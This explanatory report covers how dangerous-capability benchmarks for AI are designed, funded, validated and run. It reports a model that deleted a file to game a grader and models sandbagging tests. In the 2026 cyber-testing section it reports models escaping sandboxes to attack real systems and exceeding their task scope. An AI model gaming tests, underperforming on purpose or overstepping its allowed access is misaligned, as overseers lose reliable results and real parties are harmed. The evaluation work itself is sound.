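Coefficient Giving says the right human comparison depends on the threat model, and it often wants results from both professionals and novices, with adequate tools, incentives, time and training. The biology team needs graduates with a search engine but no laboratory experience, to show what the attacker could do alone, and experienced laboratory scientists, to show what a knowledgeable adviser could add. Coefficient Giving treats such comparisons as a bonus in a proposal, but they should be compulsory for a threshold about helping novices, because nobody can call a model's help significant without knowing how well people do without it.

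The team should then write down which scores would settle the question. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that is easy to measure, corresponds closely to the threat model and is clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has passed it. They would much rather argue about this while designing the test than after the results are in. In their cyber example, the threshold is writing code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. Anthropic no longer ties its thresholds to tests specified in advance, so the biology team would have to propose its own scores and ask Anthropic whether it accepts them.

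Suppose the team writes 200 troubleshooting tasks. Novices solve 25% of them and scientists solve 60% (these figures are also invented). The team might propose the following rule:

- The result rules the capability out if the model's whole 95% confidence interval is below the novices' 25%.
- The developer treats the capability as ruled in if the whole interval is above the scientists' 60%.
- Anything else leads to further testing, such as a trial with human participants.

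The standard error of a score *p* on *n* independent tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side. If a model solves 19% of the 200 tasks, the interval is roughly 14% to 24%, which rules the capability out; if it solves 67%, the interval is roughly 60.5% to 73.5%, which counts as ruling it in. Scores from 20% to 66% are inconclusive. In practice the inconclusive range would be wider, because the human scores also have margins of error.

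The total score can mislead even with a rule like this. A model that solves only 19% of the tasks could still be useful if those were the ones the novices got wrong, so the team should compare answers task by task. Averaging across stages is even more misleading. If a threat model has three bottlenecks and an AI model scores 95%, 95% and 11% on them, the average is 67%, but the attacker is still stuck at the third. The team should therefore apply its rule to each bottleneck separately.

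It also matters whether the scoring gives credit for partial success. Cybench, the collection of hacking puzzles, has a pass-or-fail score for solving a whole puzzle without guidance and another for the share of smaller steps a model completes. Gekker and colleagues consider the pass-or-fail score useful for judging models that act alone, and the step score better suited to models that help a human attacker. In CB-1, the attacker is a person asking for advice, so the team would want to give credit for steps.

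### What funders and evaluators ask for

Anthropic published ten principles of good evaluations with its call for proposals. The principles have much in common with Coefficient Giving's 2025 criteria and METR's bounty guidance, as the table shows.

| | Anthropic | Coefficient Giving | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | Experts would believe that a high-scoring model could cause a major incident | A specific dangerous capability in a plausible threat model | General capabilities; success is "scary" or failure "comforting" |
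| Difficulty | The level of the framework's thresholds, or of human experts | Hard for world-class experts, probably taking days or more | At least 6 hours for a professional, and over 20 for some tasks |
| Format | A range of formats beyond multiple choice | Agent tasks only | Agent tasks, mostly with code or text |
| Number of tasks | 1,000 or 10,000 preferred to 100, other things being equal | No number | No number, but an even spread of difficulty |
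| Memorisation | Tasks outside the training data where possible | A private test set as well as the published one | No public solution, now or later |
| Scoring | Automated where possible | Fine-grained or continuous, as a bonus | From 0 to 1, ideally graded and automatic |
| Human comparison | Experts, often useful | Professionals and novices, depending on the threat model, as a bonus | Estimated time for a professional |

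All three want hard, realistic tasks that a model can't solve from memory. They differ on how closely a task should follow one threat. Coefficient Giving prefers testing cyberattacks to testing general coding, and would rather still test the main obstacles in a cyberattack. METR thinks that if an agent could finish a wide variety of expert projects lasting several days, it would be hard to declare it safe by ruling out threat stories one at a time. It therefore tests broad ability and doesn't need every task to match a threat. METR's approach makes sense for a model acting on its own, which might do harm in a way that no threat story describes. For CB-1, which specifies a kind of user and a known weapon, the specific tests Coefficient Giving prefers give results that are easier to interpret.

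The format rules fit CB-1 less well. Coefficient Giving would fund only benchmarks for agents, partly because it thinks most catastrophic risks come from them. The model in the CB-1 scenario is an adviser, so the biology team would have to turn its troubleshooting questions into an agent task to qualify, perhaps by giving the model a folder of laboratory records and software to analyse them. That might make a better test, but the threat model doesn't require the model to act as an agent.

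Nobody in the table bans multiple choice, although the agent-only rule has nearly the same effect. METR objects even to an agent task with a yes-or-no answer, because the agent could skip the work and guess. It suggests hiding a random ten-character string for the agent to find. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public bodies that work on AI testing, still covers multiple-choice tests in its guidance for new third-party evaluators, and expects automated tests to be among the first that newcomers run. OpenAI writes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, giving them a prompt written as though by a user. A multiple-choice test still makes sense as a cheap way to identify weak models, provided nobody takes a high score as proof that a model has the capability.

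The number of tasks depends mostly on the budget. At a score of 50%, the 95% interval extends about 3 percentage points either side with 1,000 tasks, 10 with 100 and 18 with 30. At METR's published rates, 1,000 tasks of 20 hours, each with three human attempts, would cost $12 million to $21 million, whereas a $500,000 grant pays for only a few dozen. Anthropic accepts small sets if the quality is high, and a funder who wants tasks lasting days has little choice but to do the same. Graded scores help, because recording that a model completed six of ten steps gives the evaluator more information than recording only that it failed. Even then, a team with 30 long tasks should not claim to distinguish 55% from 65%.

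### The assumptions between a score and a threshold

Even a well-designed test measures only performance on its tasks. Evaluators need further assumptions to draw a conclusion about weapons from the results. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three main assumptions for a model that already exists: evaluators have considered all the relevant threats, the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks, and evaluators have drawn out the model's full capabilities.

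Failure at a proxy task rules out a dangerous capability only if every model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy. In the biology example, the proxy assumption is that a model that can't diagnose failed experiments also can't give a novice significant help. That would be false if the novice could take a route that avoids the difficult laboratory stage, or if the model could help by some means other than diagnosis.

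Ruling the capability in requires the reverse, that a model that can do the proxy can also do the dangerous thing. This is much harder to establish with one set of tasks. The model could solve all 200 troubleshooting problems and still be no help with release, which CB-1 also covers. Or it could give excellent advice that a beginner can't carry out, which only a trial with human participants would reveal. The team's rule therefore has the developer *treat* the capability as ruled in, because the score is a reason to apply the safeguards but doesn't prove that a graduate with the model could succeed.

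A high score may also come from something other than the skill under test. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which the model had to reproduce the contents of a file. The model deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got an almost perfect mark. In another case, a model wrote out a command and its correct result without running it, because the puzzle had been in its training data. Disconnecting the model from the internet stops it from looking up answers but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. The biology team faces the same choice. It could give the model a fixed collection of reference documents, much as METR suggests for software tasks.

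The elicitation assumption is easier to satisfy for misuse by people than for a model acting alone. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators more access than any user will get, such as a version without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. If the model still fails, an ordinary user is unlikely to do better. A model acting alone might use methods the evaluators don't know about, or deliberately underperform in the test, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming full elicitation in that case. They are also pessimistic about proxy tasks for autonomous models, which might cause harm in ways a human wouldn't, without needing the skills tested. On their account, an evaluation for CB-1 is easier to justify than one for a model that might sabotage its own developer.

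Using a test as an early warning adds further assumptions. Developers often look for precursors, abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the dangerous capability must really depend on the precursor, and that the gap between the two must be long enough for someone to notice and stop. They don't think anyone can yet predict the size of that gap, or show that it exists. If laboratory troubleshooting and the rest of the dangerous capability appear in the same model, the warning comes too late.

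Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Since they also believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, their proposal is close to a case for stopping development. A funder can use the idea without accepting that conclusion, by asking applicants for a one-page list of the assumptions behind a benchmark, with the evidence for each. The list would take little work to write and would expose both of the failed proxies.

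### Whether benchmark grants speed up capabilities

A hard and realistic benchmark also gives developers a target to train on. This objection applies to the May 2024 award described in Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,045,620 for Princeton University to build a benchmark that tests agents on software engineering tasks, under Assistant Professor Karthik Narasimhan. It recommended another $547,452 for Carnegie Mellon University, where Professor Graham Neubig would lead work on a benchmark of web-based tasks from the jobs of software engineers, managers and accountants.

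A critic objected that both professors were developing agents. Narasimhan described his aim as building autonomous systems, and Neubig had co-founded a company that was making an open-source software development agent. A grant to measure agents might therefore also help fund the development of better ones.

Open Philanthropy had answered this in general terms before it made either grant. In its 2023 call, it excluded proposals whose main purpose was to design better agents, but accepted that some grantees might improve agents incidentally while producing their first results. At the launch, its staff told applicants that they expected most of the effort to go into measurement, and that withholding a benchmark could sometimes reduce the risk.

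The funder had also asked 47 relatively senior people who worked full-time on existential risk from AI whether such a programme would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative, although 11 said their first instinct was that they were torn. The survey shows that the funder was not acting against the opinion of its own field. It is weak evidence about the programme's effect, because the funder chose whom to ask and nobody had measured whether benchmarks speed up development.

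That effect would be hard to measure. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to improve at software engineering, and without the Princeton benchmark they might have trained against another one. But this argument also weakens the safety case for the grant, because general coding ability is only distantly related to any particular threat. By 2025 Coefficient Giving explicitly preferred tests of dangerous capabilities to tests of general coding, and the Princeton project would have been harder to justify under those criteria. The same call invited work on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into training targets, so the funder was by then treating the objection as an open research problem.

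Keeping some tasks private, as Coefficient Giving requires, prevents models from memorising the answers, but a company could still write thousands of similar tasks and train a model on those. Companies have a reason to do this in biology too, because drug companies would pay for a model that can rescue a failed experiment. The team in the example could publish its method and a few sample tasks and give the full set only to safety testers, but other scientists would find it harder to check the benchmark for mistakes.

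## Independence, model access and the right to publish

A team with a well-designed test still has to agree with its funder, and with any developer whose models it will test, on who pays, who owns the tasks, who may see them and how the test may be used. If the team will also run the test, it has to negotiate which version of the model it gets, for how long and with which safeguards off, and who may publish the results. These terms are easier to settle before there are results that one party may dislike.

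### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. It doesn't test for a dangerous capability, but it was at the centre of a dispute in January 2025 about what a developer gets when it pays for a benchmark.

Epoch AI describes its funding agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It approached several possible funders before reaching the agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI was still finalising that set when it published the account. Epoch AI could test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

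Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only in time for its o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the funding first became public when OpenAI announced a record score.

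More than 60 mathematicians had created the problems, and many didn't know that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI acknowledged that its agreement had allowed it to tell them that. Any who objected to working for OpenAI therefore had no chance to refuse. The post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* stated its author's belief that most contributors had expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch AI running the benchmark.

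Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they started, and to publish the same information without being asked. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. It kept taking OpenAI's money, and OpenAI had already commissioned a further set of harder problems.

Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had trained a model on the problems, though none of this shows that it did. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call cited OpenAI's result with a note that OpenAI had run the test itself and had access to the benchmark. A holdout set helps detect such training, but 50 problems is a small sample. If a model solved about half of the other 250, its holdout score would have to be about 15 percentage points lower before chance became an unlikely explanation, even if the two sets were equally hard.

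Developers want their models to score well on mathematics, but they have the opposite incentive on tests of dangerous capabilities. A high score on a weapons test, for example, can mean expensive safeguards and a delayed release. A developer that has seen the tasks could train its model to fail them, and Coefficient Giving has asked for research on how easily someone could do this without being caught. A holdout set would help here too, because a model would look suspicious if it failed the tasks its developer had seen but solved similar ones the developer hadn't seen.

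A team that takes a developer's money should therefore try to keep ownership of the tasks. If it can't, it should at least keep the solutions to a large holdout set. It should also insist on the right to name its funder from the first day.

### Who pays the evaluators

A pooled fund is supposed to make evaluators more independent of the developers whose models they test. In its November 2024 call for proposals, the AI Safety Fund said that it was "independent of its funders" and that criticism of those funders would not stop a proposal from being funded. Applicants also had to be eligible under its conflict-of-interest policy.

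Since then, management of the fund has passed from the Meridian Institute to the developers' own group, the Frontier Model Forum. When the Forum announced the second round of grantees in December 2025, it described "a rigorous review process" but did not say who made the decisions or whether its member companies took part. A conflict-of-interest rule for applicants does not show whether they did. There is no sign that the companies steered the awards, but the 2024 statement was easier to believe when an outsider ran the fund. The Forum could restore some of that confidence by naming the reviewers and publishing the rules that keep its members out of their decisions.

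Evaluators have different sources of income. METR relied on donations in 2025 and said it took no money from AI companies, although it accepted free computing credits from them. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their users, has a grant from the AI Safety Fund. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) records that Apollo also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic helped pay for the fund, so its money supports an outside tester of its models. The connection is indirect, since the grant is for building monitors, not for testing Claude.

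SecureBio has the most varied income of the three. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the group's work in 2025, lists a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving alongside industry grants and government contracts. SecureBio also licenses its evaluations to several leading developers and does projects for them, including collecting expert scores and assessing models before release.

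Mueller and Donoughe's main argument for licensing is that it gets the tests used. They call it a "durable pathway" into real decisions for tools that might otherwise have remained academic. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's benchmarks or evaluations in their model reports or risk frameworks. Licensing can also help pay for correcting mistakes and writing harder questions after a grant ends. Because SecureBio has several customers, it depends less on any one of them than Epoch AI did on OpenAI for FrontierMath.

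An evaluator that sells licences may worry that customers won't renew if it keeps producing inconvenient results, even if nobody threatens to leave. A developer with a licence may also run the test itself, which raises the same concern as in-house testing. Several of SecureBio's benchmarks are private, so other scientists can't check them.

SecureBio has a further conflict because it also helps developers make their models safer. It has supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics that developers used in designing several leading models. If it later assesses one of those models, it will partly be judging its own work. In Europe, it will build tests for a regulator that oversees some of the companies likely to buy its licences. Financial auditors have a similar problem, since the companies they examine pay their fees.

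There is no public evidence that any of this has changed a result. Still, the case for licensing is much stronger for building tests than for judging models. A developer that buys a good set of virology questions gets the same questions no matter who else pays SecureBio. Assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold takes far more judgement, and evaluators that do so should at least publish how much of their income comes from the developer concerned.

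Refusing developers' money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR still needs companies to let it test models before release, and they can decide not to.

### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

A model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and cautions that a capability shown in one setting may not carry over to another. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have refused, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the evaluator may have written a poor prompt. Better access lets the evaluator eliminate some of these explanations, so it matters most when the evaluator is trying to show that a model lacks a capability.

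Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model into the levels below.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Released product only | Send prompts through the normal interface, subject to filters and usage limits | Very little about the underlying model |
| Black-box, before release | Query the model, ideally with filters off, refusal training absent and its reasoning visible | The model probably can't do the task with the prompts and tools the evaluator tried |
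| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model, control how it picks words and see the probabilities it assigns to them | Extra training didn't bring out the ability either |
| White-box | Also inspect and alter the model's internal states | The strongest evidence, including some against a hidden ability |

If an evaluator can test only the released product, its findings also come too late to inform the release decision.

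The biggest practical improvement within black-box access is a "helpful-only" model, a version never trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for both this version and the one the developer plans to release. An evaluator needs both because the helpful-only version shows what the model can do, and the release version shows how much of that the safeguards keep from users. AISI also wanted to be able to turn the filters on and off and to fine-tune the model.

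Black-box results depend on the evaluator's skill with prompts and tools, and developers usually know their own models better than outsiders do. A Coefficient Giving staff member wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* that leading companies could draw significantly more capability out of a model than outsiders could. AISI therefore wants to hold regular technical discussions with the developer's testers and compare their internal results with its own.

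Grey-box access makes evaluation results depend less on both luck and skill. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30% of the time. An evaluator who asks it 100 times will get an estimate with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If the evaluator can see the probabilities behind the model's choice, they can read the rate directly from one query. This works for short answers but is much less useful for tasks in which an agent takes hundreds of steps.

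White-box access could help when a model deliberately underperforms. Researchers working with open models, whose internals anyone can examine, have used it to find harmful abilities and behaviour that prompting alone missed. However, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed commercial model by January 2026.

Evaluators also benefit from information about the model. An evaluator who can read the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, can tell whether the model failed because of an instruction. Information about the training data can show whether the test was in it. Developers can still help if they share less than this. For one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but it did not share those results, so METR could not check the claim.

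Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three packages. The most basic, with black-box access, suits a minor update or a low-risk model. The second adds grey-box access and more information, and suits a model clearly more capable than the last. They reserve the third, with white-box access and full internal reports, for the largest jumps in capability or for releases that depend on the result. The packages are also their interpretation of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers to "appropriate" access without defining what that means in practice.

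The second package seems the right minimum for a threshold like CB-1. A developer that wants to show its model can't help a novice make a weapon has to consider that someone may get past the model's refusals, and an evaluator can't judge how much the model would then help by testing a version that still refuses. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer this package now without significant security risks.

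Some of the developers' worries about access are reasonable. Outsiders may be able to work out parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a real attack. People who test models for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Developers can limit these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording how they use it.

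A private test stops being private once the developer has a log of every question. AISI asks for guarantees that companies won't log its tests. If a developer wants records for security, it and the evaluator could compromise by having the developer store them where its training teams can't see them.

Coefficient Giving expects access to models to become harder to get as companies tighten their security, and has offered to pay for technical solutions. One is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that could run a test without revealing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient and easier to use before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

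### How long evaluators get

Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues knew of no leading developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

In October 2024, AISI described three tiers of testing, with worrying results at one tier leading to the next. Automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. More thorough testing, with people writing special prompts and new attacks, took another one to two weeks. Full testing by outside experts, sometimes with an uplift study, could take several weeks. By these timings, a one-week window barely covers the automated tests, and 20 business days covers the first two tiers with little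 or no time left for the third.

An evaluator with a few days can find obvious problems but has no time to build new tools or repeat a test that went wrong. If the model scores low, nobody can tell whether it would have scored higher with a second week of testing. A short window therefore makes a reassuring result more likely, whether or not anyone intended that.

Better preparation can save some of the lost time. AISI writes and reviews its tests before it gets the model, so it can run them immediately. It has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it is hard to decide how similar the two must be, and developers may keep changing a model until shortly before release. An agreement should identify the exact version under test and set aside time for a quick check of the final one.

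Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. For example, evaluators who can see word probabilities need fewer repeated runs. But Charnock and colleagues warn against treating time and access as interchangeable, because evaluators usually need more time to use the extra access.

Testing windows are short, and a developer can't wait for a team to invent a biology test after its model is finished, so funding tests in advance is clearly useful. A funder that wants its test used before release should ask applicants how long a full run takes, including marking, because even an excellent test will probably be too late to inform the decision if it takes six weeks.

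### Testing with the safeguards off

Evaluators remove safeguards to measure a model's full capabilities. In the summer of 2026, several cyber tests run without safeguards caused real incidents.

Anthropic began reviewing the records of its cyber evaluations on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude models might have reached the internet. A week later, it disclosed three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. The incidents took place in an outside evaluator's test environment that had mistakenly been left connected to the internet.

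The evaluator was Irregular, the firm whose advice on writing tasks appears earlier. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in another Irregular test, and Irregular said that the incidents its customers disclosed all came from the same fault in one evaluation scenario. Developers often hire the same few evaluators, so one firm's mistake can affect several companies.

AISI had a separate incident in late July. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that models took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. AISI had given the models internet access, since real attackers have it, and had switched off some safety filters. It accepted that its design choices had partly made the incident possible, but said it had not expected such severe behaviour.

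Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for what Reuters reported as "several weeks". It had resumed them by 31 August, when it published the conditions in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now has to agree to a set of practices:

- Tests run in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and the evaluator checks the seal before each evaluation.
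- The evaluator first has the model look for weaknesses in that environment, under close human supervision.
- The evaluator confirms that each task has a solution, because models facing an impossible task are more likely to go looking for one outside the test.
- Every prompt states which systems the model may and may not touch.
- A monitor watches each run as it happens, alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

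AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it described its changes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its control of internet access, started monitoring tests in real time, and reconsidered the design of its evaluations and test environments. By then it could resume most of its work.

These precautions will cost evaluators money. A university group that could once run a hacking benchmark on a rented server now needs a secure environment, a monitoring system and someone to respond to alerts to test unreleased Claude models without their cyber safeguards. Few of the funding calls were written with these costs in mind, and a funder that wants small groups to run such tests may have to pay for shared facilities.

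Restrictions on internet access may make the tests less realistic, since a model may score lower without it than it would in real use. Anthropic will consider exceptions if it and the evaluator can work out how to detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits. Without an exception, evaluators who want to rule out a capability will have to allow for whatever the model could have done with internet access.

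Contracts also need to define "safeguards off" more exactly. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models lacked the usual filters and monitoring but still had their safety training, so they were not helpful-only models. A test on a model with safety training could miss an ability that the training keeps it from using. If the contract only specifies "without safeguards", the evaluator can't tell whether the model will still have that training.

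SC Media's commentator proposes another contract term, which would give customers the right to be told if a test is later found to be faulty. If an evaluator discovers after three months that it misconfigured an environment, it should be able to tell each customer whether the fault affected their runs. This requires a record of the software version and settings used for every result. The term would be useful well beyond security, because a developer that relied on a low score to release a model would want to know if the test had been broken.

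### Who may publish

FrontierMath shows that publishing involves several separate permissions. Epoch AI could publish any model's score but needed OpenAI's consent to share the problems and, at first, to say who had paid for them. A team whose contract allows it to "publish results" may still be unable to tell readers what they need to judge those results.

Developers have good reasons to check a report before it comes out, since it might contain trade secrets, a way around their safeguards or information that would help someone make a weapon. But they can also use the review to remove findings that are merely embarrassing. Readers of METR's heavily redacted November 2026 report on Anthropic, for example, can't easily tell which redactions were necessary.

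A fair agreement would give the developer a fixed time to ask for cuts, limit the grounds for those requests to security and trade secrets, and let the evaluator say where it made cuts and whether they affect its conclusions. It would not give the developer a veto over the conclusions.

AISI has shown that an outside evaluator can publish unwelcome results about a named model. In September 2026 it reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with the cyber filters off. Astra completed an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI also published the main weakness of its test, which is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of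 a simulation.

The British government funds AISI, so OpenAI can't threaten its income. But AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could withhold its next model. A small nonprofit would be in a weaker position, since losing access to one large developer could end much of its work. The more an evaluator depends on a company's goodwill, the less a formal right to publish protects it, because the company could respond to unwelcome findings by withdrawing access.

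The right to publish should also cover test conditions. The Coefficient Giving staff member wants evaluators to report, among other things, how much work they put into prompts, which tools the model had, how many attempts it got, and how much time and computing power they used. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a model failed after evaluators had tried hard for a month or after three days of testing with its refusals still on.

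Selective publication is harder to prevent. If an evaluator needs permission to publish anything, readers won't know whether a missing report means that nobody tested the model or that somebody disliked the results. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a publication date before testing starts. AISI goes further and drafts its report before it gets the model, including the kinds of claims it expects to make, so that neither side can easily change what the report covers after seeing the results.

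## Validating a benchmark before it is relied on

A benchmark based on a careful threat model can still have wrong answers in its key, or too few questions to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Somebody has to check for these faults before a developer relies on the score. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Safety Fund supported, is a useful example because its makers have explained how they checked it and where they still have doubts. Each question describes an experiment, and the test-taker has to say what went wrong or what to do next.

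### Writing and reviewing the questions

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the nonprofit built the test by recruiting virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, some of them at the American Society for Virology's annual meeting. Their experience averaged almost six years. SecureBio counts 68 experts who wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, but AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* puts the number of virologists at 57.

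Other experts reviewed and edited every question, and neither they nor the question writers knew each other's identities. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer with a web search. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. At least a third of the original questions were removed during this process. A funder should expect similar losses and pay for more questions than it needs.

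SecureBio left out general methods from molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous to include. Excluding the hazardous virology is sensible, but the test therefore lacks some of the material most relevant to the threat.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bacterial benchmark from Nemesys Insights was built. The team collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts by writing new ones, having people play the attacker, and searching existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and kept only the prompts for which a good answer would provide more help than ordinary search tools. This left 1,010 prompts, about one in seven. Some of the prompts concern steps of an attack that have little to do with biology.

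These prompts can also name real biological weapons agents. A companion paper by Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, argues that the published information about such agents differs from that about harmless stand-ins, so a model's ability may differ between them too. Ackerman and colleagues consider it safer to name real agents because the benchmark has no answer key, though this means somebody has to judge every answer.

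A group at Stanford University built *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) from 40 puzzles used in four professional-level hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Many published puzzles can't be rebuilt or solved, so the group wrote a solution script for each of the 40 and runs the scripts automatically to confirm that the puzzles still work. A working solution is stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion. In virology, the nearest equivalent would be to repeat the experiment.

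LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse, avoids this problem in its section on laboratory protocols. Question writers put a mistake into a working protocol, so they know the right answer. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, kept this method for the benchmark's successor and told question writers that the mistake must cause a clear failure. The method also makes the test less realistic. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, doubt that planted errors resemble real ones, and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

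### Wrong answer keys

Expert review misses a lot of mistakes. Mathematicians had vetted FrontierMath, whose problems have definite answers that a program can check. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, so 42% of the problems had errors. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review was flagging fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

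OpenAI found similar problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix. The benchmark came from an earlier clean-up in which three software engineers checked each candidate task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

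The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests required a function name that was not in the instructions, so a model could fix the bug and still fail. If correct solutions failed on all 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9% at the time, and its remaining failures were very weak evidence about its ability.

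OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In the audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. In a human review, five engineers looked at each flagged task separately, and 249 were judged broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken, but the true figure could be higher because neither review covered the unflagged tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the whole set, reports that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks whose tests accept incomplete solutions.

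A wrong answer key or an overly strict test makes a model look weaker than it is, while a lax test makes it look stronger. Underestimating the model is worse when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a developer could rule out a capability the model has. Adding more questions written in the same way doesn't help, since the same proportion of them will be wrong.

How a team searches for faults also affects which ones it finds. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI checked only tasks that a strong model often failed. That is an efficient way to find unfair tests, but it can't show how many of the other 362 tasks have tests that accept bad solutions. A team should also read a random sample of the answers that passed.

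Virology questions are harder to audit than mathematics or coding questions. The answers in SecureBio's key are the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently gave a different answer. Either the models share an error or the experts are wrong. A new expert panel could help settle these cases by reviewing both answers without knowing which came from a model. Funders should reserve some money for this review, because the most useful disagreements appear only after strong models have been tested.

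### Human baselines

SecureBio gave each of its virologists a set of questions on the methods they said they knew best. The virologists, who could use the internet according to Ho and Berg, scored 22.1% on average. On the whole test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6% and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%.

Comparing o3's 43.8% directly with the experts' 22.1% slightly understates the model's advantage, because o3 answered every question and the experts answered only those in their own specialties. SecureBio also compared each expert with the models on the same questions. In that comparison, o3 did better than 94% of the virologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro was at the 81st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the 75th. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024.

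Surprisingly, specialists got almost four-fifths of the questions in their own fields wrong. SecureBio's explanation is that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying their field's consensus, while models have absorbed that consensus from their training data. If so, the models are giving better advice than a typical virologist. But some questions may have several defensible answers, only one of which is in the answer key, in which case the models may just be better at predicting which answer a panel of virologists would prefer.

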